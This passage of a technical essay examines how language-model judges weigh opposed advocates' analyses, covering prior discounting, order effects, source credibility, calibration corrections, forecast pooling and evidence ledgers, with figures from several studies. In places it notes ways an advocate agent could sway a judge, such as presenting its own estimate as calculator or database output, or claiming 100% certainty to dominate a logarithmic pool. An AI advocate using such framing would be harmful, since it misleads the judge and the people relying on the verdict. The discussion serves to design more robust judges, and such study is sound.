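- ηz covers the remaining factors that Kawada and Kellis recorded, such as formatting and how far a proposed number is from the truth.

A judge that followed Bayes' rule would give its prior a weight of 1. On arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models. An item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 should move a judge's belief from 20% to 60%, as calculated earlier. With a prior weight of 0.4, the judge moves to 78% because it gives its initial doubt less than half the weight it should.

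A model is more likely to accept a message that proposes something it already half believes. Kawada and Kellis identified each model's most common wrong answer to a question, then sent the model a message proposing it. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers it had not produced. This could be a problem when the same model serves as both advocate and judge, because the advocate may well make a mistake the judge is already inclined to make, and the judge would take it as confirmation.

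The apparent source also had a large effect. All nine models accepted more wrong answers from a tool than from a user. They also accepted more when the user introduced the same number with "my calculator showed" rather than "I believe the answer is", by a median of about 18 percentage points. No calculator was used in either case. An advocate could gain influence the same way by presenting its own estimate as the output of a model or database.

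The most worrying result for a judge agent is that a model's own checks can have little influence (ρ) on its answer. In a set of logic puzzles, 12 models had to find an assignment of true and false values that satisfied every condition. When asked only to check a proposed assignment, with room for working, 11 of them rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones. When asked to solve the puzzle after seeing a proposal, the 12 models adopted between 93% and 100% of the invalid assignments they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the invalid assignments after rejecting them all as a checker. A judge that can spot a bad item may still rely on it, so a developer should run the check as a separate step and have a program remove any item that fails before the judge gives its verdict.

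The equation also predicts that the later of two messages will count for more, because the model treats its belief after the first message as its new prior and discounts that too. Kawada and Kellis confirmed the direction of this order effect, but its size varied considerably between models.

In the drug example, the case for approval is worth 1.19 in log odds and the case against is worth −2.26. Suppose a judge starting at 50% reads one analysis and then the other, with a prior weight of 0.6. If the case against comes last, the judge's final log odds are 0.6 × 1.19 − 2.26 = −1.55, a probability of 18%. If the case for approval comes last, the judge ends at 46%, and the firm invests. With a prior weight of 0.2, the equation predicts a wider gap, from 12% to 68%. The order effects that Kawada and Kellis measured were smaller than this wider gap. Scaled to the drug example in log odds, the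 largest would slightly exceed the gap between 18% and 46%, and the smallest would be about a fifth of it.

These numbers may not carry over exactly to a judge that reads two long analyses. Kawada and Kellis used short messages without opposed advocates, and the largest models they tested had 70 billion parameters. The legal judges also didn't all favour the later argument, though five of the seven with a clear preference did.

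### Weak sources and flawed studies

A judge should give less weight to evidence from an unreliable source. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o do this. They gave the models science questions with evidence that always contained the right answer but varied in quality, for example by citing either a respected authority or an anonymous post. Both models stated more confidence when the evidence looked stronger, but their accuracy did not always improve.

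The models handled conflicting evidence less well. Kim and colleagues took a passage that supported the right answer and added sentences contradicting half of it. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 99% to 98%. Its accuracy hardly fell either, so it may have known which sentences were false. But a judge can't rely on background knowledge to decide whether a particular factory has defects. On school mathematics problems, where GPT-3.5 was usually wrong without help, evidence pointing to a wrong answer raised its confidence from 74% to 93%. Both models are old, though, and in the same test GPT-4o's confidence fell from 92% to 88%.

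Medicine is a harder test because experts have already weighed the studies. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built the MedEvidence benchmark from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit that assesses medical research. Each of its 284 questions asks how a treatment compares with an alternative. A model reads the studies behind the review, as full papers where freely available and as abstracts otherwise. It then answers that the outcome is higher, lower or no different, that the effect is uncertain, or that there is too little data.

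Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models. The best, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviews' conclusions on 62% of questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 60%. The models did worst when the correct answer was that the effect is uncertain, and they tended to give a definite answer instead. They also did worse when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. Prompting them to summarise each study's design and population and to grade its evidence did not solve the problem. Reasoning models did no better overall, and extra medical training usually made models worse.

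Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak studies, but one of their main supporting figures is less convincing than it looks. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% when none did. To decide whether a study agreed, Polzak and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone and compared its answer with the review's. The 41% figure therefore comes from questions that DeepSeek V3 had already failed to answer correctly from any single study. The weaker results on low-certainty evidence don't have this flaw, because the certainty ratings came from the Cochrane reviewers.

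The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do. Newer models are much stronger on many other tests, but accuracy on MedEvidence improved little with model size beyond 70 billion parameters, so more capable models may not be more sceptical. The benchmark is public, so a developer can run it on the model that will serve as judge.

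In the meantime, the judge should assess the credibility of each item separately before comparing the sides. For example, a judge that took the anonymous report of factory defects at face value would keep the firm out of an investment it should make.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for order effects is to run the judge twice, once with the analyses in each order, and average the probabilities. In the drug example, the judge that returned 18% and 46% would return 32%, and the firm would stay out. The average is not the correct 26%, because averaging removes the advantage of coming last but doesn't restore the evidence that the judge discounted in each run. Averaging also doesn't help with a skilful advocate, a mistaken prior belief or a flawed study, which affect both runs. A large gap between the two answers is still useful because it shows that the verdict is unstable.

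To reduce the effect of style, a developer can have another model rewrite both analyses as plain lists of evidence, similar in length. This should make the judge less swayed by fluency, vivid detail and padding. The rewrite can't supply a point that a weak advocate missed, and it may drop an important qualification, such as the small size of a trial. Neither Suttle and Lillis nor Polzak and colleagues tested this remedy, so its benefit is uncertain.

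Hiding the advocates' identities is easy and stops a judge from favouring a familiar name, but it doesn't remove the effect of skill. The judges in the legal study never knew which model had written an argument, and the strongest advocate still beat the weakest in up to 90% of trials. To even out skill between the sides, the developer has to change which side each advocate argues. Each advocate can argue both sides, as in PROClaim, and the judge can then decide the case under both assignments. This won't expose an error that both advocates share.

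The developer should hide only the advocate's identity and keep the source of each piece of evidence, which the judge needs to assess credibility. The system should take the source from its own records, since an advocate can name any source in its analysis. Kawada and Kellis similarly point out that a model can't tell from the text alone whether a number came from a calculator, so something outside the text has to verify it.

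Another approach leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its probabilities afterwards. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes CaLLM, a correction for judges that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Suppose a judge tends to give its chosen answer a probability of 80% when that answer is the longer one, but people prefer that answer only 65% of the time. CaLLM learns from labelled examples to lower the 80% in such cases. It does this for many groups of cases at once, using a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, and it can find groups that nobody has named in advance.

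Its developers tested it on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. They compared it with methods including averaging over both orders, mixing the two answers in one prompt, and adjusting for length. The table shows the median reduction in each bias, where bias is the largest gap between the judge's confidence and people's preferences.

| Bias | CaLLM | Best of the other methods |
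|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | 64% | 36% |
| Length of the answer | 60% | 22% |
| Answer from the judge's own model family | 46% | 31% |

CaLLM also raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. On one of the smaller datasets, where the judge had little position bias, averaging over both orders and mixing the answers reduced that bias more than CaLLM did. CaLLM did better than both methods once its developers gave it the order of the answers. These tests hid which model had written each answer, but the judge still showed family bias, which is another reason not to rely on hiding names.

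This kind of correction needs labelled cases similar to those the judge will face, and CaLLM worked best on the largest datasets, which had tens of thousands of cases. A firm assessing drug approvals would have far fewer. CaLLM also can't correct a bias that doesn't show up in its summary of the answers, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups.

The labels are also a problem for a judge of opposed analyses, because they record which answer people preferred. If people prefer fluent answers, the corrected judge will learn to favor them too. A developer who wants true verdicts has to use questions with known outcomes, such as past drug applications. Even then, the correction makes probabilities accurate only on average across a group of cases. The judge may answer the same case differently when the order changes, so the developer should still run both orders.

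## Averaging, choosing a side, or investigating the disagreement

Averaging a judge's answers over both orders is reasonable because both answers address the same question. But in the drug example, averaging the advocates' own probabilities leads the firm to invest when it shouldn't. The judge could instead adopt one side's figure or find out why the sides disagree. Researchers have compared these options on real forecasts, although not on forecasts from assigned advocates.

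### Two formulas for averaging

A pool is a formula that combines several probabilities into one. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, test two kinds. For two probabilities p₁ and p₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, they are:

- **Linear pool:** p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂
- **Logarithmic pool:** log [p/(1−p)] = w₁ log [p₁/(1−p₁)] + w₂ log [p₂/(1−p₂)]

With equal weights, the linear pool is the mean of the probabilities and the logarithmic pool is the mean of the log odds. In the drug example, the advocates state 90% and 15%, so the linear pool gives 52.5%. The log odds are 2.20 and −1.73, with a mean of 0.23, so the logarithmic pool gives 56%. The evidence supports 26%, and the firm invests above 40%, so both pools wrongly lead it to invest.

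The logarithmic pool gives more influence to extreme probabilities. If the advocate for approval stated 99% instead of 90%, the linear pool would rise to 57% and the logarithmic pool to 81%. A probability of 100% has infinite log odds, so the formula needs a special rule for it. Peng and colleagues follow a convention that returns 100% if one forecast is 100% and none is 0%, so an advocate could win by claiming to be certain if the opponent did not.

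### What an advocate's probability measures

An advocate's probability mostly reflects the side it has to argue. Suppose an inspector visits the factory and finds no defects, which raises the chance of approval from 26% to 81%. The advocate against approval still has to argue its side, so it may switch to citing the rival's delay and state 15% again. If the other advocate also repeats its 90%, the mean stays at 52.5% after the inspection.

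The mean depends on how the developer sets up the debate. If two advocates for approval each give 90% and one against gives 15%, the mean is 65%. Prompting one advocate to argue more forcefully could have a similar effect.

Unequal weights could give the right answer here. A linear pool with a weight of about 14% on the advocate for approval returns 26%, but the developer would have to know the answer to choose that weight. Learning the weights from past cases doesn't help much if the advocates state similar figures every time. If they always say 90% and 15%, fixed weights give every drug the same number, which is at best the share of past drugs that won approval.

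Averaging would also fail if each advocate honestly reported what its own evidence showed. Starting from a probability of 50%, an advocate with only the evidence for approval would report 77%, and one with only the evidence against would report 9%. The table compares the pools with a third method, which adds the log odds instead of averaging them.

| Probabilities | Mean of probabilities | Mean of log odds | Sum of log odds |
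|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 15%, as the advocates state | 52.5% | 56% | 61% |
| 77% and 9%, from each side's own evidence | 43% | 37% | 26% |

If both advocates report honest log odds, the judge gets the right answer only by adding them. Each advocate has evidence that the other's figure leaves out, so the figures add as log likelihood ratios do. Averaging halves the total and leaves the answer too close to 50%. If the prior isn't 50%, the judge also has to avoid counting it twice.

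Adding the log odds of two forecasts counts any evidence they share twice. If two agents each say 75% after reading the same trial result, adding their log odds gives 90%, when the combined forecast should still be 75%. Most sets of forecasts share some of their evidence but not all of it, which is one reason some forecasters move an average further from 50%, a correction called extremizing.

### Sincere forecasts with random errors

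Averaging works much better when every forecaster is trying to be right. Let p̄ be the mean of several forecasts p₁, p₂ and so on, and let o be the outcome (1 or 0). Then:

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the expected Brier score of a forecast picked at random. The first term on the right is the Brier score of the mean forecast, and the last term measures how far the forecasts spread around that mean. The spread can't be negative, so the mean scores at least as well as a random pick does on average, and better whenever the forecasts differ. For example, if a claim proves true, forecasts of 60% and 80% score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while their mean, 70%, scores 0.09.

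This advantage exists because squared error is convex, meaning its curve bends upwards. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) use the same argument in *AIA Forecaster* to justify averaging. In their example, a forecaster who always says 50% scores better than one who says 0% or 100% at random.

The argument holds for any set of numbers, including the advocates' 90% and 15%, so it doesn't show that a mean is a good forecast. If the true chance of approval is 26%, the advocates' mean of 52.5% has an expected Brier score of 0.263, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

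A mean is accurate only if the errors cancel. Averaging ten forecasts with independent random errors of the same typical size reduces the variance to a tenth of that of one forecast, but an error that all ten share remains in full. The advocates' errors come from their instructions and would cancel only if both advocates exaggerated by the same amount. In the drug example, one advocate is 64 percentage points too high and the other is 11 too low.

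Peng and colleagues tested how often averaging forecasts helps in practice. They used forecasts by 70 language models from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events that are scored once the outcomes are known. They formed 1,121 pairs of models and compared each pair with a stronger model outside it. The simple mean scored at least as well as both members in 66% of pairs. In the rest, the better member outscored the mean. This is consistent with the convexity argument, which only compares the mean with a randomly picked member.

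Weights learned from other questions raised the share to 96%. These weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could also lower a pair's forecasts if those were generally too high. Peng and colleagues split the questions at random into learning and testing sets, so closely related questions could have ended up in both and made the learned weights look better than they were. Even with learned weights, only 28% of pairs matched the strongest model in their group, compared with 6% for the simple mean.

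A weaker forecast can still improve a stronger one if it contains different information. Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with prediction market prices. On 1,610 questions, the market had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system had 0.126 (lower is better). The best combination gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106, better than either alone.

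### The AIA Forecaster's supervisor

Alur and colleagues built the AIA Forecaster at Bridgewater AIA Labs. The system gives the same question to ten agents, normally running on OpenAI's o3 model. Each agent searches the news independently, using what it finds to choose its next search, then returns a probability and its reasoning. None of them has a side to defend. They disagree because an agent may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate (how often such events usually happen), and because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

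A supervisor agent reads the reasoning of all ten and identifies where they disagree. It searches for evidence on those points, then returns a new probability and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction as high, medium or low. The system replaces the mean with the supervisor's probability only if the rating is high. Finally, it applies a statistical correction called Platt scaling.

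Alur and colleagues compared this supervisor with simpler ways of combining ten forecasts, using 498 ForecastBench questions. The scores in the table are from before the final correction, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast picked at random | 0.1182 in one comparison, 0.1199 in another |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
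| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of the ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor searches and overrides the mean only at high confidence | 0.1125 |

Asking a model to pick the best forecast worked about as well as picking one at random. Letting it write its own forecast helped a little but was still worse than taking the mean. Alur and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models gave too much weight to outliers. A mean of ten forecasts gives an outlier a tenth of the weight, however persuasive its reasoning.

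The supervisor had the best score, but it beat the mean by only 0.0015. Alur and colleagues gave no uncertainty intervals for any score in the table. The score for a random pick differed by 0.0017 between their two comparisons, more than the supervisor's lead.

On these questions, the finished system's lead of 0.0145 over o3 alone was statistically significant (p = 0.0025), but its lead of 0.0034 over a group of expert human forecasters was not (p = 0.15). These tests don't account for variation between runs of the same model. A difference between the supervisor and the mean may be easier to detect, since both are based on the same ten forecasts, but their scores alone are weak evidence that the supervisor is better.

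The published scores also don't show which part of the supervisor's process helped. Unlike the model that wrote its own forecast, the supervisor looked for disagreements, ran new searches and discarded changes it wasn't confident about. Searching probably matters most, because giving the ten agents a search tool improved the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140, six times the supervisor's lead over the mean. On 64 live market questions, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than always answering 50%.

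Searches can also make a system look better than it is. When researchers test forecasts of past events, a search may return a page that reveals the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results did this. Removing the flagged results changed the score by only 0.0002, but they ran that check without the supervisor, which makes further searches.

A developer adapting this design for opposed advocates can copy the searches but not the fallback. When the AIA supervisor is unsure, it keeps the mean of ten sincere forecasts. A judge that falls back on the mean of two advocates' estimates returns 52.5% in the drug example. A better fallback would be the mean estimate of several agents that read the same file and both analyses but have no side to argue. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

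### Searching for evidence during the dispute

PROClaim, the courtroom-style system for checking COVID-19 claims, searches for evidence while the advocates are still arguing. In each round, each advocate names a gap and proposes a search to fill it. The system builds the search from the last four messages of the debate, the gap and any missing evidence the advocate noted when reviewing its previous turn. A court agent rewrites the search to make it more precise, and the system retrieves up to three passages.

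The system admits a passage only if it differs enough from the evidence already in the file. It represents each passage as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and calculates:

novelty = 1 − highest similarity to any passage already in the file

A passage needs a novelty of at least 0.20. Searching stops when more than 70% of the results repeat existing evidence, when new results add little relevance, or after ten rounds. Average novelty was close to the 0.20 threshold from the fourth round on, so most of the useful searching happened early.

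This rule saves the judges from reading near-duplicates, but it can't detect whether two passages share a source, so the judges still have to group the evidence by source.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested what each part of PROClaim contributes by switching it off on the same 120 claims.

| Version | Accuracy | Pieces of evidence per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.7% | 67.5 |
| No searches during the debate | 74.2% | 37.5 |
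| No swapping of sides | 77.5% | 54.0 |
| One judge instead of three | 78.3% | 68.8 |
| No self-review by the advocates | 80.8% | 81.5 |

The searches made the largest difference, equal to nine claims out of 120. Without the searches, the judges agreed more (Cohen's kappa rose from 0.468 to 0.599), perhaps because they all read the same smaller file and missed the same things.

The version without searches also had no rules for ending a debate early and was limited to three rounds per debate. The limit probably didn't lower its accuracy, since its two debates per claim ran for 6.0 rounds in total, compared with 5.5 in the full system. Chance is a more serious concern, because three runs of the full system scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%, a 16-point range that is larger than the 7.5-point effect.

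Chowdhury and colleagues also gave the claims to GPT-5-mini, the model behind the plaintiff, in a single call with retrieved evidence and no debate. It was right 85.8% of the time, using 19.3 pieces of evidence per claim. This simpler method got five more claims right than the full courtroom with its three judges. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the courtroom leaves a record of how the verdict arose and that its instability can reveal doubtful claims, both of which are useful.

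### Voting on premises and voting on conclusions

Designers of a system with several judges also have to decide what the judges vote on. Suppose the drug will win approval only if regulators accept the trial and the factory passes its inspection. Three judges each predict whether each condition will be met, then conclude whether the drug will be approved.

| | Regulators accept the trial | Factory passes | Drug wins approval |
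|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The system approves if it counts votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results, but not if it counts votes on the conclusion directly. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise when several judges apply a legal doctrine with more than one condition.

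In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this problem affects a wide range of voting rules, not only majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent collective answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, treats all voters equally and treats all propositions the same way. A developer therefore has to give up one of these requirements, for example by letting the votes on the premises decide the conclusion.

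The choice affects which mistakes the system makes. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. If both premises are true, voting on the premises reaches the right verdict 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the conclusion. If exactly one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly predicts approval 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises therefore recognises more true claims but also accepts more false ones, so the firm should choose according to which mistake would do it more harm.

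Averaging probabilities has the same problem. Suppose one judge gives the trial premise 95% and the factory premise 40%, another judge gives the reverse, and the premises are independent. Each judge then puts approval at 38%, so the mean of their conclusions is also 38% and the firm does not invest. Averaging the judges' probabilities for each premise first gives 67.5% for both premises. Multiplying those means gives 46%, and the firm invests.

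PROClaim splits each claim into premises, but its judges vote only on the whole claim, so their votes don't show which premise they disagreed about. If the judges also voted on each premise, the system could use those votes to decide where to search next, but the verdict would depend more on how an agent had split the claim. In the worst of PROClaim's three runs, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the split had skewed the searches so that the system missed more false claims. Agreement between the judges stayed at its usual level in that run, so it could not be used to detect the problem.

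PROClaim's panel benefits from having judges that make different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 rejected too many true claims, and Hermes 3 often answered "inconclusive" on true claims. PROClaim scores an inconclusive verdict as "supported", so a panel verdict of "inconclusive" on a true claim counts as correct, which hides some of the judges' excess caution. If the judges were equally hesitant about false claims, a set with more false claims would have more inconclusive verdicts counted as errors.

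A vote also fails when most of the judges share a mistake, even if individual judges have the right answer. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) let the judges discuss the case and revise their answers, and report higher accuracy than with a majority vote. However, agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than the same agreement beforehand, because judges, like advocates, may simply move towards each other's answers.

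### When to average, investigate or leave the question open

Averaging is appropriate when several agents have sincerely tried to answer the same question from much the same evidence. This includes repeated runs of one judge, runs with the analyses in a different order, and forecasts by different models. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that 86% of the Fall 2025 winners in AI forecasting combined several forecasts. In the AIA tests, most of the benefit came from the first five forecasts, so a developer rarely needs dozens.

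The judge should investigate when the disagreement depends on a checkable fact that could change the decision. Suppose the only evidence of factory defects is the anonymous report, which puts the chance of approval at 48%. If the firm invests now, it expects to earn 0.48 × 1.5 − 0.52, or about 0.20 for every 1 at risk.

An inspector has a 60% chance of finding defects. The chance of approval would then fall to 26%, and the firm would not invest. If the inspector finds the factory clean, which has a 40% chance, the chance of approval would rise to 81%, and the firm would invest and expect to earn about 1.03. The expected gain with an inspection is therefore 0.4 × 1.03, or about 0.41. The inspection is worth having if it costs less than about a fifth of the stake.

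By contrast, once an inspector has confirmed the defects, the judge has no reason to look into the rival's delay, because the firm would stay out either way.

After an investigation, the judge should base any change in its probability on what it found, and it should be able to name the new evidence. The AIA supervisor's high-confidence rule has a similar purpose, but it relies on the model to rate its own confidence. A stricter rule would accept a change only if the judge cites a document that was not in the original file, or shows that an existing item is false or counted twice.

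When nobody can settle the disputed fact before the firm has to decide, the judge should report the question as unresolved, name the fact, and give the current probability along with the probability under each answer. In the drug example, it would report 48% now, 26% if the factory has defects and 81% if it doesn't. The firm needs the 48% because it may have to act today, and "inconclusive" alone would give it no basis for a decision. The other two figures show how much an inspection could change the estimate.

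If the sides disagree only about how serious the defects are, the judge should report the probability under each likelihood ratio, such as 26% for 1/8 and 41% for 1/4. If it finds the two ratios equally plausible after considering all the evidence, it can average the two probabilities to get about 33%, and the firm stays out. Averaging is legitimate here because the weights express the judge's own uncertainty about the evidence, regardless of which sides the advocates were assigned.

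## Writing the weights down as likelihood ratios

A judge has to write down its likelihood ratio before it can report different answers under different ratios, such as 26% under one and 41% under another. An evidence ledger is a table that records the ratio for each piece of evidence as two probabilities, the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true and the chance if it is false. A program then combines these into a verdict, and anyone who disagrees can point to the number they would change. Language models have had mixed results with ledgers, mainly because good ratios are hard to get.

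### The ledger as an algorithm

1. Fix the claim and the prior. The claim needs a deadline and a test that settles it, such as "regulators approve the drug by 31 December". The prior usually comes from how often similar claims have proved true.
2. List the evidence items and group them by source.
3. For each item, ask how probable it is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false.
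4. Discount the item if the report of it may be wrong.
5. Take the items already in the ledger as known when answering for the next one.
6. Divide the first probability by the second, take the logarithm, and add it to the log odds of the prior.
7. Convert the total, L, back to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^−L).

As long as each answer takes the earlier items as known, the order of the items changes their individual ratios but not the total. If the news report of the trial comes first in the drug example, it gets the ratio of 3 and the trial result gets 1.

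The prior may also already include some of the evidence, which would then be counted twice. Suppose the 50% prior was the approval rate among drugs whose trials had met their goals. That rate already reflects the trial result, so the result's likelihood ratio should be 1, and the chance of approval would be 10% instead of 26%.

### Discounting a report that may be false

A judge rarely has a fact itself, only somebody's report of it. Let a be the probability of the fact if the claim is true, and b its probability if the claim is false. Let h be the chance that the source reports the fact when it is real, and f the chance that the source reports it when it is not. The report can come from a real fact or from a mistake, so:

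P(report | claim true) = ah + (1 − a)f

P(report | claim false) = bh + (1 − b)f

Dividing the first line by the second, and writing k for h/f, gives the ratio to enter in the ledger:

ratio of the report = [1 + a(k − 1)] / [1 + b(k − 1)]

If the source is useless, k is 1 and so is the ratio. As the source gets more reliable, the ratio approaches a/b, its value for a confirmed fact. The formula assumes that the source's mistakes depend only on the fact, not on the claim, which may not hold for an expert paid by one side.

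For the anonymous source in the drug example, k is 0.9/0.1, or 9. With a at 5% and b at 40%, the formula gives the same ratio as before, 1/3, and a 48% chance of approval. The shortcut of multiplying the logarithm of 1/8 by 0.9 gives a ratio of about 1/6.5 and a 30% chance of approval, so the firm would wrongly stay out.

The ledger should record both a and b, because the discount depends on their values and not only on their ratio. Suppose the defects were ten times rarer, at 0.5% and 4%. The ratio for confirmed defects would still be 1/8, but the same anonymous report would have a ratio of only about 1/1.3, because most such reports would be false alarms.

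When a source names one answer out of many, the weight of its report also depends on which answer it gives. Kawada and Kellis give the Bayesian weight of such a report as log[r/(1 − r)] − log ν, where r is the probability that the source's answer is right and ν is the probability that a mistaken source would give that particular answer. With a yes-or-no fact, a mistaken source can give only one wrong answer, so ν is 1 and the report multiplies the odds by 9, as above. If the source says that the trial had 412 patients, and a mistaken source would give that figure one time in a hundred, the report multiplies the odds by 900. Specific details are good evidence unless there is an easy way to get them wrong, such as misreading a column in a table.

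### The drug example in logarithms

This ledger uses the same prior and ratios as before, and also shows the two probabilities behind each ratio.

| Item | If approved | If not | Ratio | Logarithm | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, trial met its goal | 90% | 30% | 3 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| A2, news report, given A1 | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| A3, management is confident | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
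| B1, factory defects | 5% | 40% | 1/8 | −2.08 | −0.89 |
| B2, rival's delay | 10% | 12% | 1/1.2 | −0.18 | −1.07 |

The total gives the same 26% chance of approval as before. But the judge might treat the news report as separate evidence, even though it describes the same trial, and give it a ratio of 3. This would add another 1.10, bringing the total to 0.03 and the chance of approval to 51%, so the firm would invest.

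Anyone reading the ledger would see that the judge entered the same trial twice. The error can't be detected from the 51% verdict alone, because a careful judge could reach that figure on evenly balanced evidence, and it is close to the 52.5% average of the two advocates' figures.

### Two forecasting systems with different results

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared this kind of sum with a language model's direct estimate. The paper's main system is an agent that searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step it rewrites a short record containing a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. The model chooses the probability without a formula.

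Murphy tested three models on about 400 ForecastBench questions and found that keeping this record raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. The index is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), so higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Listing the evidence on each side can therefore help even when nobody puts a number on each item.

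Murphy then replaced the model's probability with an explicit sum. For each batch of search results, Gemini 3 Flash answered two separate prompts. One told it to assume that the answer to the question was yes, the other that it was no. In both cases it rated how typical the results would be on a scale from 0 to 10. The weight of the batch was:

λ = log[(score if yes + 0.5) / (score if no + 0.5)]

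The floor of 0.5 prevents a score of 0 from producing an infinite weight and caps the ratio for any batch at 21. Murphy also tried asking for the logarithm of the ratio in a single call, but the weights were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

The final log odds are the prior log odds plus α times the sum of the weights. An α below 1 reduces the total weight of the evidence, to allow for batches that repeat each other. For example, an α of 0.5 would be right if every fact appeared exactly twice. The table shows some of the results on 80 questions, with all methods using the same search results.

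| Method | Best α | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Model's direct estimate | none | 70.4 |
| Sum, using summaries scored alongside earlier evidence | 0.35 | 65.7 |
| Sum, using raw results scored with only the search query | 0.05 | 63.1 |
| Prior alone | 0 | 63.1 |

The best sum did almost five points worse than the direct estimate, even though Murphy had tuned each α on these same questions. With raw results, the best α was so low that the scores had almost no effect.

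Tempering also corrects double counting poorly, because it shrinks strong independent items along with the repeats. In the drug example with the news report counted in full, the log odds are 0.03, and multiplying this by any α between 0 and 1 leaves the verdict at 50% or 51%. Returning the verdict to 26% requires correcting the news report's own entry.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, had more success with a ledger of likelihood ratios. Their system, AuditForecast, first looks for a quantitative model that suits the question, such as a standard model of price movements for a question about a share price, and uses it to calculate a base probability. It then looks for factors the model leaves out. It drops any factor the base probability already covers, and merges or drops factors that share a cause. The agent gives each remaining factor a likelihood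 ratio, and the system multiplies the ratios.

Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on live questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi that resolved in April and May 2026. With GPT-5.4, it had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.1225 on Polymarket and 0.0870 on Kalshi. The same model scored 0.1342 and 0.1028 when it searched, discussed the evidence in prose and then named a probability. Market prices scored 0.1494 and 0.1060.

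It's less clear how much of this gain came from the likelihood ratios. On 369 questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the ratios improved this only to 0.0938. In the most direct test, the model weighed the factors in prose while the rest of the system stayed the same, and the score worsened from 0.0764 to 0.0815. Removing the check for shared causes instead worsened it to 0.0824. Both results favour the ledger, but they come from only 37 events, and Cao and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals.

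The two ledgers also differed in ways that could explain the conflicting results. AuditForecast had a calculated starting point and separate factors. Murphy's sum started from the market price, or from 50% if there was none, and used one pair of scores for each batch of search results. The batches averaged more than 7,500 characters before summarising, so one batch could contain the trial result, the news report and the factory defects.

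Neither study tested advocates with assigned sides. Until a study does, a developer should get both a ledger total and a direct estimate from a judge that hasn't seen the total. A large gap between the two suggests that the ledger is missing an item or has a bad ratio.

### How far models' own updates follow Bayes' rule

The ledger would matter less if a model already updated correctly as it read. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. One of their examples concerns how likely a model is to complete "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen or with William Shakespeare. The evidence is a sentence saying that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For two answers c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x:

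expected update = log[P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log[P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log[P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The model itself produces all these probabilities, in separate runs. The coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of answers, evidence and earlier conversation in ten categories. It was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters, and it rose with model size (r = 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count).

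A correlation doesn't show whether the updates were large enough. In every model they were too small, and even Qwen's averaged only 0.48 times the expected size. At that rate, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 would multiply the odds by only 2.7. But the expected updates could be too large. Imran and colleagues found the biggest shortfalls where the evidence sentence was least probable, and the probability of a whole sentence may be a poor measure of what a model infers from it. They tested only models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, up to about 15 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the models developers now use as judges.

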